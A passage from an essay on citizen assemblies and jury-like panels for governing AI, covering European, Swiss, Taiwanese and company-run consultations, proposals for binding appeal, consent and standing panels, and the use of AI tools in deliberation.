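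The jurors had little opportunity to turn that doubt into a recommendation. Because the project's subject was AI, the researchers had told the facilitators to discourage the jurors from asking whether anyone should use AI for this purpose. This put them in a similar position to a trial jury that may recommend a sentence but not acquit. One juror objected afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary".

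Pop Stefanija and Heyman, who helped to design the jury, accept much of this criticism. They add that the choice of speakers narrowed the problem further, because the jurors heard from a computer scientist and a legal scholar but not from members of local groups that share energy. The researchers also could not say what data the system would use or how it would work, because nobody had built it. The seven principles resembled the abstract lists that experts usually write without consulting anyone.

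The jury could not change a system that did not exist, and no operator had promised to follow its principles. But meeting early was also an advantage, because designers can change a plan more cheaply than a finished product. The question of whether to use AI is also easiest to settle before anyone has spent money on it, but the researchers kept that question off the agenda.

### The European panels and citizenwashing

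The European Commission also assumed that a technology would go ahead. Between February and April 2023 it brought together 150 randomly selected people from across the EU for three weekends, one of them online, to discuss virtual worlds. It asked them what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", which left little room to consider whether virtual worlds were worth developing.

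The panel made 23 recommendations. More than a quarter concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market, while only one mentioned binding legislation and only one mentioned penalties for companies. In July the Commission published its strategy for virtual worlds. Petit and Oleart (2026) found in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the Commission acknowledged the panel in the strategy but mainly used the recommendations to support its own arguments.

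Belgium ran a similar exercise on AI in early 2024, when it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty Belgians met for three weekends to discuss how AI should develop in Europe, its risks and opportunities, and what governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. They produced nine "visions", which expressed concern about AI's risks but also supported private investment and European leadership. The organisers promised to pass these to politicians as inspiration for the EU's next strategic agenda. The panel first met two months after negotiators had agreed the main terms of the AI Act, so it could not affect them.

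Petit and Oleart attended every session of both panels and call them "citizenwashing", meaning that an institution creates the illusion of acting on the public's behalf without seriously considering what the public wants. They argue that the organisers created this illusion through their choice of questions, speakers and activities. The virtual worlds panel watched a promotional video by the carmaker Renault, with no critical response. When members questioned the experts, an improvised comedy troupe also answered. On the second day of the final weekend, one member was still asking what the metaverse was.

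The most serious evidence comes from the Belgian panel. Its organisers were worried by how critical of AI the participants were in the early sessions, so they changed the speakers for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion. A court that replaced witnesses because the jury was leaning towards acquittal would be suspected of bias. The organisers may have sincerely thought that the panel had heard too much criticism, but Petit and Oleart report that none of the experts had directly attacked AI, and that the more than 40 experts included no critics from trade unions or digital rights groups.

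Other parts of the argument are weaker. Petit and Oleart note that both panels' conclusions largely matched existing EU policy, which they say reflects the interests of large technology companies. They accept that agreement with policy is not a problem in itself, and the participants might have wanted more investment whichever speakers they heard. EU support for European technology is also partly meant to reduce dependence on American companies such as Meta, so it does not obviously serve those companies. Petit and Oleart relied on their own observations, interviews and the panels' documents, which can show that organisers steered a discussion but not how much this changed the result. Measuring that would require several panels on the same question with different speakers.

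The Commission has continued to hold such panels. The latest, on democratic resilience, had about 150 randomly selected members and included AI among its topics. It ended on 22 November 2026, and its 23 recommendations went to one of the Commission's executive vice-presidents, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. It is too early to know what effect they will have.

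### Switzerland and Taiwan

Panel members in French-speaking Switzerland had more control over the agenda. In November 2025 the AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a four-day citizens' assembly with the University of Geneva. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 (about 2.5 percent) were willing to attend. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers, adjusting the odds to balance the group by age, sex, education and political views.

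The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives unusually clear figures on how volunteers differ from other people. Among those who answered the survey and gave their political position, 11.2 percent placed themselves on the right, compared with 6.8 percent of the volunteers. The weighted draw raised the share to 8.1 percent, but it could not correct for the much larger number of people who had not answered the survey.

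The members chose five issues themselves and made 20 proposals, such as creating a federal AI office, labelling work made by humans and helping people to change careers. They also wanted to limit AI's power to make decisions on its own, and summed up their attitude as "AI, good servant, bad master". Because they set their own agenda, they covered topics ranging from cybercrime to copyright in four days, and had much less time than the ICO's jurors to examine any one kind of decision. The centre published the proposals in February 2026, but no authority has to act on them.

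A 2024 assembly in Taiwan had a much narrower subject, scam advertisements that used deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI), and legislation followed within months. One set of advertisements impersonated Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do. Thousands of people volunteered, and a lottery chose 447 who mirrored the population, according to *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, the website of Audrey Tang, then the digital affairs minister.

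The members met online in 44 groups of about ten. An idea went forward only if its supporter convinced the rest of the group, as Tang describes. AI helped to facilitate the discussions and combined the groups' proposals the same day. Three measures emerged, which 85 percent of the members supported:

- Platforms should label unsigned advertisements as probable scams.
- Platforms should be liable for losses caused by deepfakes that users had not asked to see.
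- The government should slow down the connection to any service that refuses to comply.

Tang says in an interview published by archive.tw (2025) that the assembly met in March, and that parliament passed a digital signatures law in May and an anti-fraud law in July. Tang adds that deepfake advertising had essentially stopped in Taiwan by 2025.

This is the strongest case of a panel on AI influencing the law, but the account comes from the minister responsible for it. Two months is very little time to draft and pass a law, so officials had probably been preparing one already. Politicians also had good reason to act against scams without an assembly. The assembly may have affected the details, or given parties that disagreed on other matters a reason to cooperate, but parliament created the power to penalise a platform.

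Other countries are still discussing whether to hold such an assembly. An Irish parliamentary committee called for one on AI in December 2025, the national broadcaster RTÉ reported. The committee repeated the call in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Scotland, 99 officials, professionals and members of the public met for a day in spring 2026, and the resulting report supported the idea of an assembly, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* describes a campaign to make citizen deliberation part of international negotiations on AI.

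### Public input run by AI companies

An AI company can put the public's advice into a product without waiting for legislation. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, submitted 1,127 statements proposing rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. They took part online and did not deliberate together.

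Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. About half of its content overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. Saffron Huang and colleagues report in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that a test model trained on the public's version was less socially biased than one trained on Anthropic's, and about as capable.

The experiment had only a small effect on Anthropic's products. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, Anthropic said it had added one principle from the public's version, about respecting the rights of disabled people. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution, without a public vote.

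In 2023 OpenAI worked with the same non-profit on a survey of about 1,000 Americans. In a conversation published by moda, Taiwan's digital affairs ministry, Tang said the participants mainly wanted OpenAI to be more accountable to users and not to adjust its models in secret. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company later ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people to prepare for broader input on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

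In a larger effort, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, reports that the participants largely agreed with the document and that the company adopted some changes where they did not. OpenAI decided which disagreements justified a change. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such exercises as a way to help keep humanity in control of AI, but a survey that the company can overrule may do little to achieve that.

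Meta's community forums involved more deliberation. In October 2023 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll for the company with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They met in small online groups to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. Majorities were willing to let chatbots seem human and use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew about it. Meta said the results would inform its work but did not promise to follow them.

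The forum's 1,545 invited participants had no right to inspect the rules that Meta's chatbots followed. In August 2025 Reuters reported that a leaked internal Meta document had allowed the chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta staff had approved the document, and the company removed the passage after Reuters asked about it, so the journalist had more influence over that rule than the forum did.

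Claudia Chwalisz, who heads DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, criticises company exercises more generally. In a speech summarised in the organisation's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, she argues that the companies keep control of the agenda and can ignore the answers. She also objects to online-only formats and to samples that exclude people who know little about AI. Such people may use AI without realising it, or be subject to its decisions without choosing to use it.

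Chwalisz nevertheless calls the exercises "important building blocks". Government panels have similar faults, since the Commission also sets the questions and decides what to do with the answers. But voters can eventually remove a government that ignores them. People who dislike a company's rules can usually only stop using its products, and they can't do even that if their employer or welfare office has bought the products.

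### Advice without a veto

Organisers have good reasons to hold advisory panels. The RSA found that discussion eased some of its jurors' more alarmist fears and replaced them with precise concerns about transparency and explanation. The experts who took part said they understood the public's objections better afterwards. The ICO's juries challenged an assumption professionals had made about patients. A panel with no power can also consider broad questions without forcing anyone to defer to people they did not elect.

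This is evidence that citizen panels can supply community conscience. The British jurors accepted unexplained AI decisions about kidney transplants but not about criminal cases, a moral distinction that a general rule on transparency would not have made. The organisers' control of the agenda limits what panels can supply, because people cannot express a judgement on a question that the organisers have excluded.

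No panel had a real case to decide, so nullification did not arise. The Brussels jurors had to decide which fictional family would lose its electricity, but even they could not refuse to let the system choose.

The panels also had no veto. If the RSA's jurors had called automated decisions unacceptable, DeepMind and the police could have kept using them. Taiwan's assembly proposed severe measures against platforms, but parliament could have rejected them. A prosecutor cannot overturn an acquittal by changing the speakers, as the Belgian organisers did when they disliked the discussion, or by holding a new consultation with a narrower question.

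When a panel has no veto, its legitimacy depends largely on how its sponsor behaves. If the sponsor lets members question the whole project, hears critics and explains which advice it rejected, the panel can give people more reason to accept a decision. Otherwise, the panel may lead people to trust the system without good reason. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) want a global assembly on AI to be independent of both laboratories and governments. Independence would make it harder for a sponsor to steer the members, but it would not oblige anyone to follow their decisions.

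## A citizen panel with power to decide

A jury can block punishment by refusing to convict. A citizen panel would have similar power over AI only if the law barred operators from acting on an automated decision, or from running a system at all, without the panel's agreement.

Some campaigners already want binding panels. On 28 February 2026 protesters marched in London, focusing on the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Google and Meta. Their coalition asked the government to back citizens' assemblies on AI and implement their decisions, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). The University of Edinburgh report recommends that Britain make such an assembly permanent. But a law that only made an assembly's decisions binding would leave open who may bring a case, how many members must agree and whether the operator can try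 again.

### Members, cases and evidence

Service should be compulsory because, as *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes, people who volunteer for assemblies usually differ from the rest of the public in ideology as well as background. Members should also receive compensation for lost earnings and childcare costs.

Operators should not be able to remove panel members as freely as American trial lawyers can remove jurors. People's attitudes before a trial predict their verdicts, according to research cited in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026), which compares software with professional jury consultants. An operator such as a benefits agency or a large platform holds personal data on many of the people a court might summon, so it could predict their votes much better than a claimant could. A law that allowed removals only for a stated reason, such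 as a member's job at the agency, would take away most of that advantage.

The people affected must be able to start a case themselves. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software, and Canada publishes a register of the federal government's AI systems. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites research finding that the audits left any remedy to other bodies and that the register let people see the systems but not contest them. A charity should also be able to bring a case for people who are too ill or frightened to complain.

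Claimants then need evidence. In Arkansas, people with disabilities sued the state over a scoring tool that cut their hours of home care. One claimant, Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. It emerged only during the litigation that the software handled cerebral palsy wrongly and had miscalculated the hours of hundreds of people, which a letter explaining her score would not have revealed. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists the lawsuit among other challenges to automated systems and classifies how institutions resist, for example by playing down the harm, restricting the ways to complain, or conceding a little and delaying the rest.

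Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, examined 168 legal cases about automated decisions. Among the cases that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this difference almost certainly reflects which cases people bring. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having some access if they could make specific, testable claims, which is a sign of a strong case. The figures therefore cannot measure how much access helps. Still, nobody can properly challenge a risk score of 0.73 without a way to check it.

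Most claimants could not interpret the records without help. Each side would need an advocate, and the public would pay for the claimant's. The claimant's advocate would need to see internal documents, including the kind of legal advice that ministers never saw in the Robodebt case.

### Votes, second attempts and reasons

The default when too few members agree matters as much as the number of votes required. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies", in which randomly selected people would accept, reject or set conditions on a way of using personal data. It suggests that at least 75 percent should agree to either consent or refuse, which leaves unclear what happens if 60 percent favour one side. A panel on AI could use the same default as a criminal trial, so that the operator may not act until enough members agree.

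If a consent assembly refuses, the applicant may submit a revised proposal to a new one. The table shows how the applicant's chance of winning approval at least once rises with the number of attempts, assuming each panel has 24 randomly selected members who vote independently.

| Share of people who would approve after hearing the evidence | 13 votes needed, one attempt | 13 votes needed, three attempts | 18 votes needed, one attempt | 18 votes needed, three attempts |
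| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 11% | 31% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 60% | 79% | 99% | 10% | 26% |
| 80% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 81% | 99% |

If approval takes a simple majority and an operator can try three times, the operator has almost a one in three chance of winning approval for a system that most people would reject. Requiring 18 votes nearly eliminates that risk, but also blocks most systems that 60 percent of people would support. A law could instead limit the attempts by requiring the operator to show a judge, before trying again, that it had changed the system in a way that addressed the refusal. Prosecutors do not have to show a comparable change before taking a refused case to another grand jury.

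Reasons help an operator correct its system, but having to give them can discourage mercy. A panel could therefore answer written questions about the software but give no reasons when it spares someone a penalty. Jurors in some American civil trials already answer written questions about the facts, in what is called a special verdict.

Members would also need the protection that Bushell won for jurors, so the law should forbid anyone to punish them for their votes. It should keep their discussions secret and protect their jobs while they serve. It should also bar them from working for the operator for some years afterwards, because a company can disguise a bribe as a job offer.

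### Three kinds of binding panel

How these choices combine depends on whether a panel judges a single decision, a new system or a rule. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| | Appeal panel | Consent panel | Standing panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closest court body | Trial jury | Grand jury | None |
| Question | Was this decision right and fair to this person? | May the operator start using this system? | Should this rule or threshold change? |
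| Members | 12, for a few days | 24, for several weeks | 24, for overlapping terms of a few months |
| If too few members agree | The decision lapses | The system stays off | The existing rule stays |
| Reasons | None for mercy | Short reasons for refusal | Full reasons |
| Main function | Distributed veto and mercy | Distributed veto | Community conscience |

The closest thing to an appeal panel has come from online platforms. Jenny Fan and Amy Zhang (2020), in *Digital Juries*, recruited 82 people to decide content moderation cases in groups of six. In one version the jurors voted without talking, and in another they discussed the case in a chat room for at least four minutes. Participants thought both versions fairer and more legitimate than a decision by the platform alone, though not more effective. They disagreed about whether the platform should have to follow the jury's decision.

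In a survey by Pan and colleagues, Facebook users read about a digital jury but did not serve on one, and they trusted it less than they trusted experts. Serving on a jury may improve people's opinion of it, but most users would never serve.

On some Chinese shopping platforms, users known as "cyber jurors" cast the deciding votes in disputes between buyers and sellers, the news site Sixth Tone reports. The number of disputes gives platforms a practical reason to recruit jurors. eBay alone has estimated that it handles more than 60 million a year, according to Kwan, Yang and Zhang's study of juries on the shopping site Taobao. But these jurors settle disputes between users, so the platform loses little by accepting their verdicts. An appeal panel would have to bind the operator when the operator itself had done wrong.

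No one has yet tried a consent panel. Kyi and colleagues describe a fictional start-up that wants to train an image generator on photographs people had uploaded for other purposes. A citizen assembly hears from the company and independent experts, then refuses consent. Even in this design, a regulator could overrule the assembly as long as the regulator gave reasons. A binding version would remove that option. It would also need someone to argue against the operator, a role that grand juries lack.

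The closest proposal to a standing panel is the "citizen oversight jury" described by the political theorist Bagg (2022) in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*. These juries would decide whether a government decision resulted from capture, meaning that powerful interests had shaped it to their own advantage. If so, the decision would be overturned or sent back for review. Bagg prefers to give members narrow choices between rival claimants rather than open-ended lawmaking, because they then need little training and organisers have fewer chances to steer them. These are good reasons to ask a standing panel to accept or reject a particular rule rather than design a welfare system.

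*Constituency juries* proposes a similar check on elected representatives, who would have to account for their actions to randomly selected constituents with power to sanction them. Service would be compulsory, in three-month terms that overlap, which would let experienced jurors help new ones. But longer service also gives lobbyists more time to reach jurors.

Other proposals would have assemblies review AI policy more broadly. Connected by Data's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* sets out five options, including an assembly to review AI summits and scientific reports. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) would have assemblies set values and acceptable levels of risk in advance, then judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Both tasks would suit a standing panel because they call for moral judgement and can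 wait while the panel deliberates.

### A claimant challenges a fraud flag

Suppose a benefits agency pays housing support to 100,000 households, and software gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 1. When a score reaches 0.80, the agency stops the payments and asks for documents. Leila, a cleaner with two employers, has moved twice in a year, and her score is 0.84. She sends her payslips and tenancy agreements, but an official replies that her circumstances are still inconsistent. The agency also fines her £500 because she reported one move three weeks late.

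Leila appeals, and a court summons a panel of 12. Her advocate receives her file, the score, the threshold and the agency's tests of the software, and may run the software on altered versions of her claim. When the advocate changes the claim to list one employer instead of two, her score is 0.82. Changing her name or nationality does not affect the score. Listing one move instead of two lowers it to 0.71, so the extra move triggered the flag.

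The panel then hears how often the software is wrong. Checks on random claims suggest that 2,000 of the 100,000 households are committing fraud. The software flags 1,600 of those (80 percent) and 4,900 of the 98,000 honest households (5 percent). About 25 percent of the 6,500 flagged households are therefore committing fraud, compared with 2 percent of all households. The agency's advocate points out that a flagged household is about 12 times as likely as an average one to be committing fraud. Leila's advocate points out that three-quarters of flagged households are honest. A panel that heard only one of them could badly misjudge the software.

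A judge explains the law and gives the members three questions:

1. Has the agency shown that Leila was not entitled to the money?
2. Was it unreasonable to stop her payments before anyone had read her documents?
3. Should she pay the fine?

The agency wins on the first or third question only if at least nine members answer yes, so doubt favours Leila. At least nine must also answer yes to the second question before the panel can criticise a practice that affects everyone the software flags.

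Suppose two members think Leila was not entitled to the money, ten think the agency acted unreasonably, and five would make her pay the fine. The agency must then repay the money it withheld. The fine also lapses, even though she reported the move late, and nobody has to explain why. Leila benefits as she would from jury nullification, but the members are not defying the law if it expressly lets them forgive a fine.

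The panel's mercy applies only to Leila, and another panel might fine someone else who reported a move late. The finding about stopped payments should apply more widely, because the agency treats every flagged household the same way. The agency must now restore every payment it stopped before reading the claimant's documents, and read the documents before it stops any more.

The panel also asks an independent auditor to investigate the effect of moving house. The auditor estimates that 1,000 of the flagged households would have stayed below 0.80 if the software had ignored their moves, and that 900 of them are honest. The standing panel then hears both sides, decides whether catching the other 100 justifies suspecting the 900, and publishes its reasons.

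The agency can ask a court to correct a legal error in either panel's ruling. It cannot stop Leila's payments again on the same facts, but it can open a new case if it finds new evidence of fraud. If legislators dislike the standing panel's decision, they can pass a law that lets the software count house moves, but they will have to do so in public.

### Competence, speed and secrecy

Leila's panel had to follow an argument about error rates, and critics doubt that ordinary people can do this. American civil juries already decide cases about drugs, patents and engineering. Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod (1994) studied 160 American trials and found that judges and juries disagreed no more often when the case was complex. Shari Diamond and colleagues filmed 50 civil juries deliberating in Arizona and saw jurors examine expert evidence critically instead of simply deferring to it.

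Agreement with judges is only partly reassuring, because judges may not understand the software either. Statistics are particularly easy to misunderstand. William Thompson and Edward Schumann (1987) found that many participants in mock cases accepted fallacious arguments about the chance that a forensic match was a coincidence. A panel could similarly treat a fraud flag as near proof. Counts of households, like those Leila's advocate used, make that mistake easier to avoid than percentages alone do, and a neutral expert could check both sides' figures.

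Speed is a more serious problem. Xiyue argues that assemblies are unsuited to choosing an emergency response or to diagnosing technical incidents, which require quick work by specialists. Assemblies could instead set limits on emergency action in advance. A regulator could then switch off a dangerous system at once, and a panel could decide within a month whether it should stay off. Trial juries often decide what caused an accident long after it happened, so Xiyue's objection applies mainly to diagnosis during the emergency.

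A consent panel would still delay useful systems, and people can die when a medical tool arrives late. Lawmakers could require consent only for systems that the state uses to punish people or take their money, and set a deadline for the panel's decision. But developers may update a model every few weeks, and no panel could approve every version. The law would have to define which changes are large enough to need new consent, and operators would have a reason to describe every change as small.

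Companies will object that a hearing exposes trade secrets, and agencies will object that it teaches fraudsters how to avoid being flagged. Stewart's answer is to let people test a system with altered inputs without seeing its inner workings, as Leila's advocate did. Someone who could run unlimited tests might still work out how to beat the system, so the court would have to supervise and limit the tests. Members could see the most sensitive material in a closed session, as English juries have done in official secrets trials.

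### Prejudice, inconsistency and capture

A panel may favour claimants who resemble its members. Evidence from courts is mixed. The all-White jury pools in Florida produced a large racial gap, but English juries show no significant differences between their verdicts on white, Black and Asian defendants, according to *A Deliberative Democrat in the Jury Room*. Kwan and colleagues found that Taobao jurors who were sellers were about 10 percent more likely than buyers to vote for a seller. The bias almost disappeared as jurors gained experience, and it changed the result in at most 2 percent of cases.

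The voting rule gives Leila some protection, because four fair-minded members out of 12 can stop the agency. Prejudice could still affect who receives mercy, and keeping the members' reasons secret would hide it. An auditor could find a pattern of prejudice by comparing results across many panels, but could not prove prejudice in any one case.

Two panels might also decide similar cases differently. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (2021), Hu, Whiting and Bernstein tested the narrower question of whether the same jury would decide similar cases consistently. They changed the names that jurors saw on screen so that the same people could meet again without realising it. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion hardened the initial majority's opinion. Combining people's views without discussion gave less consistent results.

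Leila would worry more about a different panel reaching a different decision than about the same panel doing so at a second meeting, and the experiment did not test for differences between panels. Letting people show mercy means accepting some variation in their decisions. That does not justify variation about whether the software works, so one standing panel should settle that question for everyone.

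Another danger is dependence on sponsors, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls the major weakness of citizens' assemblies. Leila brings the case and her advocate calls witnesses, so the agency chooses neither the question nor all the experts. Bagg's narrow questions help too. But a government could still cut the panel's budget or pay too little to attract good advocates. A law could fix the budget and have the courts run the panels, though a legislature determined to weaken the panels could repeal it.

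Legislatures also have a stronger claim than panels to decide policy. Bagg notes that elections give the losing side a clear way to seek change, and that parties can organise resistance to attacks on democracy. This is a strong objection to the London protesters' demand if they want assemblies to make binding national policy. It hardly affects the case for appeal panels, which would only apply existing law to single cases.

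Standing panels are in between. Officials or contractors set most thresholds in government software, and a panel has at least as good a claim to set them. If legislators have knowingly approved a particular threshold, the panel should be able to recommend a change but not make one. Legislators should also be able to overrule a standing panel's decisions for future cases, but not to restore a fine that an appeal panel has cancelled.

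### AI assistance for panels

AI could make panels cheaper and their members better informed. It can translate for a member who speaks little English, or find the page where a witness contradicted a claim. In the DemocracyNext paper *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) see little harm in translation and transcription, because these save time without doing any of the members' deliberation for them. They object to tools that weigh the arguments for members, or that summarize a transcript and present the summary to the group as "what you said". They judge a tool by whether people can still do the task without it. Few such tools have been tested this way, so the paper's classification is mostly informed guesswork.

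One tool they favour is Cartographer, which Japanese assemblies have used after expert talks. Each member uses it to record what they think and what they do not yet understand, and the group reviews everyone's answers before discussion starts. Members still do the thinking, and confident speakers have less of an early advantage.

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) gave AI a larger role. Their Habermas Machine takes the opinions of each member of a small group, drafts statements that the whole group might support, and revises the most popular one after members criticise it. Participants preferred its statements to human mediators' 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But the mediators were other participants, so a professional mediator might have done better.

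The system looks for wording that most people will accept, which could help an assembly write recommendations. It could do harm in a panel with a veto, because a member who thinks the agency has lied should vote against the agency rather than help find a milder sentence that everyone can sign.

AI can also influence people without their noticing. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey. An agency that supplied the panel's software could sway a verdict this way without hiding any documents.

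A tool meant to help panel members controls them instead when it determines what they see, or how they understand it, and nobody can check its choices. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) proposes letting members work out for themselves why a system showed them a particular argument. In *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026) instead tried an AI platform with deliberate interruptions that encouraged people to question it, at workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin. Interruptions might reduce automation bias, but four workshops are too few to show that they do.

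English courts offer a simpler standard for AI summaries. The judge sums up the evidence before the jurors deliberate, which gives the judge considerable influence, but does so in open court, where the lawyers for both sides can object. Likewise, both advocates could challenge an AI summary before the panel members read it, and the original documents could always be available. No AI should take part in the private discussion, because the advocates could not hear what it said.

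If every panel uses the same tool, they will all miss whatever its summaries leave out, even if the tool is accurate. Members should therefore hear the claimant in person and read the main documents themselves.
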